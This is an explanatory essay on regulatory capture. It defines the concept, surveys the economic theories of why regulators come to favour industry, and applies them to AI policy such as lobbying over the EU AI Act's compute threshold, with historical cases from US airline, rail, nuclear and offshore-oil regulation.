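# Regulatory capture and AI policy: how firms and advocates can shape the rules meant to govern them

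## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be recognised?

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because a special interest influenced the people who make or apply the rules. Political scientists and economists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, largely from the history of American agencies that oversaw industries such as railroads. Critics now often accuse companies of it in debates over artificial intelligence (AI), including both companies that ask for strict rules and companies that resist them.

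The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) if their training used more than a set amount of computing power. A think-tank researcher told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that companies had tried to weaken the law by raising this threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. The companies may have been trying to keep their own products out of the law's reach. They may also have been giving useful advice, because computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and a low threshold could cover harmless models and leave the regulator with too many to supervise. Their letters and meetings with officials would look much the same in either case. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because firms have technical knowledge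 that officials lack.

### Four definitions

Most later work starts from the economist George Stigler's claim in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a few firms with much at stake organise more easily than millions of voters who each lose a little. He also allowed that the state may thrust regulation upon an industry, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018). Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. His claim is therefore a hypothesis about who benefits, and it gives no way to tell a rule that serves an industry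 at the public's expense from a rule that serves both.

In a 2006 literature review quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a wide and a narrow sense of regulatory capture. In the wide sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Neither sense fits AI well. The wide sense does not require any harm, so a patients' group that won a clearer warning label would count as having captured the drug regulator. The narrow sense covers only monopolies already under an agency's control, which AI developers are not.

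Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, in either the text of the law or its application. This must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and a single favour would not be enough. They use "industry" as shorthand, because labour unions can also capture a regulation, as can activists who value safety or the environment more highly than the public does.

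Wei and colleagues, writing about AI, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both the harm to the public interest and the industry influence are necessary, so it isn't capture when legislators write a bad law without any help from companies, or when a company persuades them to pass a good one. The definition at the head of this section is the same, except that it uses "special interest" instead of "industry".

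The two accounts differ over intent. Carpenter and Moss find no capture unless firms "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, whereas Wei and colleagues require only that the influence led to the outcome. If a company's executives successfully lobby for a rule that they sincerely but wrongly believe is good for everybody, that is capture under Wei and colleagues' two-part definition, but not on a strict reading of Carpenter and Moss.

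### Who is captured, and in which direction the rules bend

Special interests can capture the officials who write detailed rules and enforce a law (agency capture) or the lawmakers who write the statute (legislative capture), in which case the law serves those interests from the start. Stigler hardly separated the two, as Carrigan and Coglianese note, although legislators and officials answer to different people and have different things to gain. His own examples, state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing, came mostly from legislatures. The distinction matters for remedies because an honest agency can do little with a statute that already favours a special interest, and a captured agency can make a sound statute ineffective by failing to enforce it.

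In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies turn them into detailed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agency publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and must consider them before it issues the final text. Congress has passed no general law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, so much of the activity is in the White House, which acts by executive order, and in state legislatures. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council of member governments amend and adopt them. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and national authorities enforce much of the rest. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its regulators apply existing laws, and the government's AI Security Institute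 tests models but cannot make binding rules.

Capture can make rules too strict or too weak. Entry-barrier capture produces strict rules that established firms can meet but new rivals cannot. The established firms then earn rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow. Examples include requiring a regulator to approve every new trucking route and exempting existing firms from a new standard. Stigler and his predecessors worried about this kind of capture, and Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI still use the term only in this sense.

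Corrosive capture, a term from Carpenter and Moss, produces weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules. They think much of the plausible capture of recent decades has been corrosive. An agency may leave its powers unused, or it may use its jurisdiction to keep stricter authorities out. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised. This overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption. Not all deregulation is corrosive capture, however. Carpenter and Moss consider repeal by an elected legislature less likely to be capture than a quiet weakening inside an agency, because voters can punish legislators in repeated elections but may never hear about the agency's changes.

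The definitions do not specify how the influence works. It may come through money, threats or the hope of a later job. Information capture is influence gained by controlling what policymakers know, whether by withholding information, selecting it or flooding them with it. In cultural capture, officials are swayed by shared identity, personal ties or the prestige of those they regulate, without payment or threat, and they may not notice it. Even so, Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate that suits an industry as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it.

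### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, which they measure by how much the public still benefits from the regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a wholly new one in its place.

Capture is weak if the rule still serves the public better than no rule would, though less well than it would have without the influence. It is strong if the rule leaves the public worse off than no rule would. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would have been worth 100 to the public without lobbying, and having no rule is worth 0. If lobbying reduces the rule's value to 60, the capture is weak, because the public has lost 40 but would lose the other 60 if the rule were repealed. If lobbying turns the rule into a barrier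 that keeps out better and safer products, and its value falls to minus 20, the capture is strong and the public would gain from repeal. Repeal is less useful against corrosive capture, in which lobbyists weaken a rule. If they weaken the testing rule until it is worth nothing, or less than nothing once the paperwork is counted, the capture is also strong, but repeal would not restore the missing 100. Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the framework in that case.

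This measure does not depend on the regulator's motives. An official who thinks only of the industry's interests may still run a weakly captured programme, provided that the public benefits from it. In an essay on ProMarket, however, Carpenter measures capture by industry control. He describes strong capture as policy that industry effectively crafts and implements, and gives the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. The two measures can give different results for the same agency, so calling an agency "strongly captured" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified. Carpenter and Moss expect some weak capture to be fairly common, and they regard the evidence in their book as partial support. If they are right, finding capture is seldom enough to justify abolishing the rules.

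### "Bureaucratic capture"

"Regulatory capture" is usually another name for agency capture, but some writers also apply it to officials who serve themselves by enlarging their own budgets and mandates. GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* includes the power that bureaucrats gain through mission creep, the gradual widening of an agency's task. The economist Simeon Djankov and his co-authors made a similar argument in 2002, concluding from a cross-country study of the rules for starting a business that strict rules appeared to benefit mainly politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss object that the study considered only two possibilities, good regulation and captured regulation, and treated evidence consistent with capture as proof that such rules are captured everywhere.

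Self-serving officials may do real damage, but it is awkward to call them captured, since an outside interest may not have influenced them. Carpenter and Moss list "bureaucratic drift" among the explanations that compete with capture. The term could still apply if the officials themselves counted as a special interest, but then the most useful question about a captured agency, who influenced it, would no longer have an informative answer.

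### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss say that anyone alleging capture should first state a view of the public interest. That view has to be "defeasible", which means that argument or evidence could show it to be wrong. They leave the choice of standard open, so it could be what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or a welfare economist's sum of costs and benefits. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter proposes a more workable standard: the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This suits agency capture, where one can compare what officials do with what the law requires. It is little help with legislative capture, where the statute may itself be a product of capture, or in the many parts of AI policy that have no statute yet. There is also little agreement on what AI regulation should achieve, as the 17 interviews by Wei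 and colleagues yielded 14 different goals for it.

The next requirement is evidence that policy moved away from that public interest and towards the special interest. Engstrom (2013), in an essay calling for more rigour in discussions of capture, stresses that this involves a difficult counterfactual. Nobody observed what the policy would have been without the influence.

The accuser must also show that the special interest intended the shift, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Many claims fail this test. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows that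 Olney expected capture, but, as Carpenter and Moss remark, it provides no direct evidence of whether the commission did as he predicted. They think the American case that comes nearest to meeting the whole standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find industry causation hard to prove.

The lobbying over the AI Act's threshold falls well short of showing regulatory capture. An accuser would have to say which threshold served the public and why, perhaps by pointing to the harm that models just below it could do. They would also need drafts that show legislators moving away from that threshold, and records or testimony linking the move to companies that wanted it for their own benefit. A report that companies lobbied for a higher threshold provides only part of the evidence for that link, and none for the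 other points.

Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard may lead scholars to miss real cases, though they judge over-diagnosis to be the more common error at present. This seems fair as a comment on the literature, but it is less reassuring to a legislator who suspects capture and cannot see inside the firms. Wei and colleagues used anonymous interviews partly because most information about industry influence is not public. For the same reason, failure to prove capture is weak evidence that none took place.

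### Why a rule that suits a firm proves little

Stigler thought one could infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is virtually certain to succeed.

Stigler's study of trucking shows that data suggesting capture can also have an innocent explanation. He found that in the 1930s, American states with short railroad hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set tighter limits on truck weight. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese explain that hauls may have been longer in other states because those states were thinly populated. A heavy truck on an empty road endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits.

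Firms' support for a rule that governs them is just as ambiguous. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms which already complied with the US workplace standard on cotton dust no longer asked for changes to it. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard may have lasted because American institutions make any policy change difficult, or because the public wanted it. A frontier developer's endorsement of a testing rule it already meets is ambiguous in the same way. Carpenter and Moss (2013) add in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, that officials may be representing constituents, or that public and industry interests may coincide on the point at issue.

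The official record can also mislead, because a company may be cited throughout a final rule without having changed any of it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023 by a scholar named Love. In roughly two-thirds of the places where agencies cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

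Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, and the study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture. This counts against the suspicion that companies use public comments to overwhelm AI regulators with citations. But the study did not examine what agencies did with the comments or what companies told officials in private.

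People who allege capture also have interests. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some charges of capture in the AI debate, and the corporate statements they cite as apparently self-serving include one from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A firm that dislikes a proposed rule has an incentive to say that a rival engineered it. The accusation could still be true, but it needs the same evidence as anyone else's.

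## Why would a regulator come to serve the firms it regulates?

A few firms can organise more easily than millions of voters. Suppose a rule raises prices, so that each of ten firms gains 100 million dollars a year and each of 130 million households loses 10 dollars. The firms gain 1 billion dollars and the households lose 1.3 billion, which leaves society 300 million dollars worse off. Each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, but a household that spent an afternoon reading the draft rule would lose more than 10 dollars' worth of time, so almost nobody protests.

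The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including those who did nothing for it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. This free-rider problem is much worse for large groups. If a campaign for the rule costs 20 million dollars, one firm could pay for all of it and still be 80 million dollars ahead. The households could match that with about 15 cents each, but no single household's contribution would change the result, and nobody has a cheap way to collect the money.

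### What an industry buys

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* treats regulation as something an industry buys from a political party with votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Voters can do little to stop this because they vote rarely and on all issues at once. A traveller has reason to compare trains with planes before buying a ticket, but gains almost nothing from studying transport policy. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives each of them a reason to finance an opponent. People who mildly dislike oil import quotas, farm subsidies and airport subsidies won't make up for the lost support, because few of them choose a candidate based on any of these issues.

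Stigler also explained why an industry would often rather have a rule than money. By his figures, American oil import quotas cost consumers at least 5 billion dollars a year, while 2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. An industry may also want the state to fix its prices or hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted to suppress margarine.

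Stigler's own evidence for this was thin. Besides the truck-weight limits, he looked at when American states first licensed 11 occupations. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was large, or concentrated in cities and so easier to organise. Only nine of his estimates, fewer than half, were statistically significant. All nine supported his prediction, but he admitted that the results were "not robust". Veterinarians fitted the theory better. Their customers are livestock farmers, who can also organise, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both its logic and its evidence.

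A bigger difficulty is that the argument seems to rule out laws that legislatures do pass. Clean-air laws, for example, impose large costs on a few firms for the sake of small benefits to millions of people. Stigler did allow for rules that hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and thought the same theory could account for them. He also noticed that industries rarely get exactly what they want. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But he had no general account of what limits an industry's gains.

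### Why the industry does not get everything

In "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman modeled a regulator who wants political support and can get it from both consumers and the industry. Support is a function M(p, π), where p is the price consumers pay and π is the industry's profit. It falls when p rises and increases when π rises. Profit grows as the price climbs from the competitive level, and peaks at the price a monopolist would choose.

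The regulator raises the price until the support gained from the industry by a further small increase just equals the support lost among consumers:

(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The right-hand side is positive as long as consumers mind paying more. dπ/dp must then be positive too, so profit is still rising at the price the regulator picks. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the regulator's price must be lower than that.

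In an invented example, a product costs 20 dollars to make, and buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Competition would bring the price down to 20 dollars and profit to zero, while a monopolist would charge 60 dollars and earn 1,600. The regulator gains one unit of support for each dollar of industry profit, but consumers withdraw 40 units for each dollar added to the price. The regulator gets the most support by compromising on a price of 40 dollars, at which the industry earns 1,200. If consumers withdrew no support, the regulator would choose the monopoly price. If they withdrew 80 units per dollar, it would choose the competitive price, and the industry would earn no profit.

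Regulation can therefore push prices either way. It raises them in an industry that would otherwise be competitive, such as trucking, and lowers them in one that would otherwise be a monopoly, such as electricity supply. Peltzman expected regulation to be most common near these extremes, because a change in price wins the most support there. Consumers facing a natural monopoly may be better off with a regulator who partly favours the company than with no regulator. This would be a case of weak capture.

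The model's weakness is that nobody can observe M directly. An economist who sees a price of 40 dollars can infer that consumers had some political weight, but could have explained a price of 30 just as easily by inferring a different weight. The model can be tested only if evidence other than the price, such as press coverage or an approaching election, shows that the weights have changed. It also treats the regulator as a single person, with no difference between legislature and agency.

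### What an agency can hide

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models the legislature and the regulatory agency as separate actors. The legislature buys something from a firm, or sets the terms on which the firm may sell it, without knowing the firm's true costs, so it employs an agency to find out. The agency sometimes obtains proof that the costs are low and sometimes learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide proof and claim to have learned nothing.

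Suppose that a job costs an efficient firm 80 million dollars and an inefficient one 100 million. A legislature that must have the job done but can't tell which kind of firm it is dealing with has to offer 100 million. An efficient firm then collects a rent of 20 million, only because the legislature doesn't know it is efficient. If the agency finds this out and reports it, the legislature pays 80 million and the rent disappears. The firm would therefore give up to 20 million to keep the agency quiet.

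Favours to officials are expensive to deliver, however, because they have to be secret or indirect. A well-paid job for a former official, for instance, costs the firm more than it is worth to the person who takes it. Let R be the firm's rent, and let each dollar of benefit to the official cost the firm 1 + λ dollars. The most that the firm can offer is then worth R/(1 + λ) to the official. If s is the official's reward for reporting the evidence, honesty pays when

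s ≥ R/(1 + λ)

If R is 20 million and λ is 1, the reward must be at least 10 million. The legislature then spends 90 million in total, which is still less than 100 million. If the firm could deliver favours at no extra cost, λ would be 0, the reward would have to be 20 million, and an honest report would save the public nothing.

The danger grows with the firm's private information because R comes from that information. If an efficient firm's costs were 60 million instead of 80 million, the gap would double, and so would the rent and the reward needed to protect it. If the legislature already knew the costs, the firm would have nothing to buy. Doubling the size of the contract also doubles the rent. The same reasoning applies to a safety inspector who learns that a product needs an expensive repair, with the repair cost in place of R.

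The legislature can respond by making the regulator's silence less valuable to the firm. It might reimburse most of the firm's actual costs instead of paying a fixed price, so that an efficient firm profits less from its low costs. Economists call this a low-powered incentive scheme. It gives the firm less reason to cut costs, so the possibility of capture can make regulation less efficient even if no official ever takes a favour.

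In an earlier abstract of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole also rejected Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whichever group would pay most for it. In their view, a group gains power over the agency when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because a dishonest official can withhold information. A group that would benefit from disclosure has less reason to influence the agency, since an honest report already gives it what it wants.

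The model leaves out legislative capture because it assumes the legislature wants good regulation and lacks only information. It also assumes the agency has the skill to find things out. If an agency cannot test a product, it has no findings to suppress, and the firm can keep its rent without corrupting anyone.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

These models leave out people who support a rule because they think it is right. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this gap after he began reviewing draft regulations for the US government in 1976. He was surprised to find that many regulators understood economics well, and that some industry representatives feared he and his colleagues would succeed in removing costly rules.

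In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign openly for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competition for a day. The two groups don't have to like each other or even speak. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and, in the general form of the theory, the bootleggers provide money and organisation.

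Yandle thought that such coalitions affect the form of a rule as well as its chances of passing. American regulators required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost. He suggested that regulators prefer a uniform rule because it is easier to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong. A company may also prefer an expensive method if it costs competitors even more. Environmental campaigners may not object, as long as the air gets cleaner.

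Critics of AI regulation have cast AI companies as the bootleggers and safety advocates as the Baptists. Even where the description fits, it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Sunday closing laws might do more good by reducing drunkenness than harm by enriching bootleggers, in which case the Baptists would have been right to support them. Noll's objection to Stigler applies here too, since anyone who looks for a business that gains from a rule will nearly always find one.

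Yandle himself later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 article leaves out voters entirely. That makes it hard to say when a moral campaign will succeed, because politicians presumably listen to the Baptists partly because some voters agree with them.

### Paying politicians to do nothing

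Politicians can also make demands instead of waiting for requests. McChesney, in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), started from the fact that groups organise to avoid losses as well as to obtain gains. A politician can therefore raise money by threatening a harmful rule and then agreeing to drop it. According to Sidak's summary of the central claim in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, self-interested officials take part of the wealth that they refrain from seizing altogether.

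Suppose a politician proposes a price cap that would cost an industry 50 million dollars and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The expected loss is 20 million, so the industry would rather contribute 5 million to the right campaigns than run that risk. The bill then dies in committee. The politician started this exchange, and the companies are worse off than if nobody had proposed the bill. But an outsider sees only that they gave money and escaped regulation, which looks like corrosive capture.

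A review of McChesney's later book *Money for Nothing*, published by the Independent Institute, stresses that he meant his theory to supplement the older ones, in which politicians create rents for favoured industries. Both kinds of exchange could occur in the same legislature. Extortion is hard to identify in practice, though, because a sincere legislator may also propose a strict bill, accept contributions and drop the bill after hearing good objections. The theory also requires the threat to be credible. Companies will stop paying politicians who never carry out their threats, so some harmful bills must pass, and the theory gives little guidance about which.

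### Identity, status and relationships

An official may also favour an industry without expecting to gain from it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators had so often accepted the banks' arguments for deregulation before 2007, when many of those arguments were already disputed. Money and future jobs may explain part of it. Kwak looked to cultural capture for the rest, particularly the effects of group identity, status and personal relationships.

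Psychologists and economists have observed each effect in experiments. Swiss officers in training were more trusting towards members of their own platoon, even though platoons were randomly assigned. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people labelled "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in effect at random. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could see her working, but only if they often shared shifts. These results make Kwak's account plausible, but none of the subjects was a regulator deciding policy, so the results don't show how much such pressures matter inside an agency.

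In one telling anecdote from Kwak, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak thinks status mattered most where the subject was technical. Officials who might not understand the mathematics of a new model of bank risk had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new method that famous economists supported.

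Personal relationships could help any side, but they take time to build, so Olson's problem applies here too. While Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010, a coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations campaigned for stricter rules. Once the work moved to the agencies, the coalition could not keep up. In early 2011 the chairman of the US derivatives regulator estimated that over 90 per cent of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations.

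Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, because people who cannot assess an argument tend to rely on their opinion of the person making it. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate. The influence does not always favour industry. People often join an environmental agency because they want to protect the environment, and their sense of belonging may work against the companies they regulate.

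Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. An official who has absorbed the industry's outlook and one convinced by a good argument will give the same reasons for the same decision.

### Deregulation against an industry's wishes

Stigler's leading examples of what an industry can obtain from the state included control over entry to airlines and trucking. Within a decade of his article, Congress had removed most of that protection, although many of the protected firms, including most airlines at first, wanted to keep it. If the best-organised group controls regulation, it is hard to see why that group would lose its protection.

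Peltzman's model allows for such a loss. In the example above, the regulator no longer raises prices once consumers react twice as strongly. Firms may also fight less hard to keep protection if rising costs have wiped out the profits it used to bring. But a model in which deregulation follows from a change in political weights does not explain why the weights changed.

Yandle offered some reasons why regulated firms came to want deregulation. New technology can make a protected business obsolete, as microwave and satellite links did for parts of the American telephone monopoly. People move, and the old routes no longer suit them. Higher fuel prices made it more costly for truckers to follow the roundabout routes and make the empty return trips that regulation imposed. These changes are less useful for explaining deregulation where firms resisted it to the end. For those cases Yandle pointed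 to new information, which may show voters that a rule does them more harm than good, and to individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the airline regulator in the late 1970s. Yandle believed that such people made "a very great difference", but his account of supply and demand doesn't predict when they will appear.

Deregulation is harder to explain with the other theories. Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants good regulation from the start, which doesn't explain why it tolerated the protective rules for so long. On McChesney's account, politicians should be able to collect money from a protected industry by threatening to deregulate it, and a politician who carries out the threat gives up that income. He could reply that the two sides failed to agree on a price, but the same could be said of any law that hurts an industry.

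Kwak did not write about airlines, but his mechanisms may help explain Kahn's influence. Academic economists also had prestige, and by the 1970s many of them regarded the airline rules as indefensible. Officials who wanted their respect had a reason to turn against the airlines, just as later bank regulators had a reason to side with the banks.

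## What do past cases of capture show?

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Kahn's agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress set up the system in 1938 to promote air travel as well as regulate it. Sixteen existing airlines, later known as the trunk airlines, received permanent rights to the routes they already flew. The board admitted no new trunk airlines in the next forty years. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that the board had approved none of the 79 companies that applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974.

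The airlines' influence came largely through the board's procedures. A new airline had to prove that the public needed its service, and established airlines could argue at the hearing that the newcomer would only take their passengers. Hearings could last for years, which favoured airlines that already had income from flying.

Passengers could see what this cost them because the board had no power over flights within a single state. In 1974, the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. Good weather and heavy traffic in California may explain some of the gap, but fares were also low in Texas after Southwest Airlines began flying there in 1971. The trunk airlines did not keep all the extra money as rent. They could not compete on price, so they offered more flights and better meals, and many planes flew half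 empty.

The reversal began with Kennedy's 1975 hearings, which used these fare comparisons to make an obscure subject easy to understand. Presidents Ford and Carter both supported reform, and Carter appointed Kahn. The board began allowing discounts and new competition before Congress changed the law. This made the remaining protection less valuable, and United, the largest airline, had already endorsed deregulation. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Inflation-adjusted fares fell after deregulation, but they had also been falling before 1978 as aircraft improved, so deregulation explains only part of the decline.

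However, the airlines may not have been entirely responsible for the board's policy. Congress wanted a stable industry in 1938, and a board that took the statute seriously might have turned away many newcomers without any pressure from the airlines.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Historians disagree about whether the railroads wanted regulation. Farmers and merchants had long complained that railroads gave secret discounts to large customers and charged more for some short journeys than for longer ones. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, Congress passed the act largely in response to decades of public demand. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were among its main supporters. They had tried to end price wars by forming pools, which shared out traffic or revenue, but the pools collapsed whenever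 a member cheated, and a government agency could have held them together.

Some evidence supports Kolko's view. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* describes the 1879 Senate testimony of Albert Fink, who managed a pool of eastern railroads. Fink supported a ban on secret discounts and asked for legal pools under a federal railroad commission. But the 1887 act prohibited pooling, which was what the railroads wanted most. *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013) uses the railroads' support for the act to test his thesis and argues that libertarian writers overlooked weaknesses in his evidence because they liked his conclusion.

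The new commission was weak. If a railroad refused to obey a ruling, the commission had to sue it in federal court, as the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* explains. This weakness suited the railroads, but it does not show that they designed the law. Congress later gave the commission real power over rates, and in 1911 it used that power to refuse the railroads a general rate increase.

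The evidence for capture is stronger after 1935, when Congress extended the commission's authority to trucks. The railroads and some of the larger trucking companies had pressed for this. New truckers now needed a certificate, and existing carriers could object to their applications. In the 1950s courts ruled that dressed poultry was an agricultural product and therefore exempt from the trucking rules. The price of carrying it fell by about a third, which gives a rough idea of how much other customers were overpaying.

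Congress removed most of the controls on trucks and railroads in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995. Before deregulation, the commission had served the railroads badly too. It was slow to let them drop unprofitable lines or change their prices, and several large railroads in the north-east went bankrupt around 1970. Its record looks more like that of the regulator Peltzman described, who divides favours among several groups, than that of an agency controlled by one industry.

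### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to decide whether those stations were safe. In 1956 its own advisory committee of reactor experts warned that too little was known to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit could operate safely there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

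The commission also held back unwelcome findings. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated an estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do, but the commission did not release their work until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, some of its safety experts described doubts that their superiors had not acted on. Much of the harm was to the quality of safety research and to public trust, which are hard to measure.

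In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving promotion and research to a new energy agency and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited many of the same staff. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator.

This was probably not regulatory capture, because the nuclear power industry hardly existed in 1954. Congress wanted one, and the commission spent years creating it. Companies benefited and lobbied, but officials who had staked their careers on nuclear power needed little persuading.

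### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, inspected offshore oil rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven workers and spilling more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, Time's *The Minerals Management Service* said there was "no doubt" that the agency had been captured, but that it was too soon to know whether poor regulation had led to the blowout.

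The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) found that inspectors at the Minerals Management Service office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, commonly accepted meals, hunting trips and entry to shooting contests from the companies they regulated. One wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In the summer of 2008, an inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. The district manager said that most of his inspectors had worked on the same platforms and had known people in the industry since childhood: "Obviously, we're all oil industry." This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, except that the inspectors also accepted gifts.

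But the investigators also found that gift-taking had fallen sharply after the MMS dismissed a supervisor for it in January 2007, more than three years before the blowout. The chief counsel of the national commission on the spill looked for ethical lapses that might have helped cause the blowout and found none, according to a passage reprinted on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

The commission's co-chairs put more weight on the agency's conflicting duties. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, told Congress that the MMS often put revenue and permits above safety because politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted more access and faster permits. The agency was also short of money and expertise. Before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed, and no regulation specified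 how to run the test or what counted as passing. Even so, Graham and Reilly traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

In *Captured by Disaster*, Carrigan (2014) thinks that pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more oil mattered more than the structure of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Congress paid little attention to safety for years. Carrigan's earlier research, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), questioned whether collecting revenue corrupted safety regulation. The MMS kept the two jobs in separate units, with the revenue staff in Colorado and most of the regulators near the Gulf, and the worst scandals involved the revenue unit.

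The Lake Charles inspectors worked on the safety side, so misconduct extended beyond the revenue staff. Carrigan's point about political pressure is harder to answer, and Graham and Reilly partly agree with it. If voters wanted cheap oil and their representatives passed that wish on to the agency, the oil companies' influence explains less of what went wrong.

The agency also knew too little about the industry. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) reported that the MMS had no direct data on whether the barriers that prevent blowouts were working. From 2006 the MMS required companies to report losses of well control, but the Gulf had no more than eight a year. It did not collect data on kicks, the smaller and more frequent inflows of fluid that can lead to a blowout. The drilling company Transocean counted its own kicks in North America, which rose from 7 in 2006 to 19 in 2009. By contrast,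 Norway's regulator tracked near misses and the performance of safety barriers across its industry, and used the results to plan its supervision.

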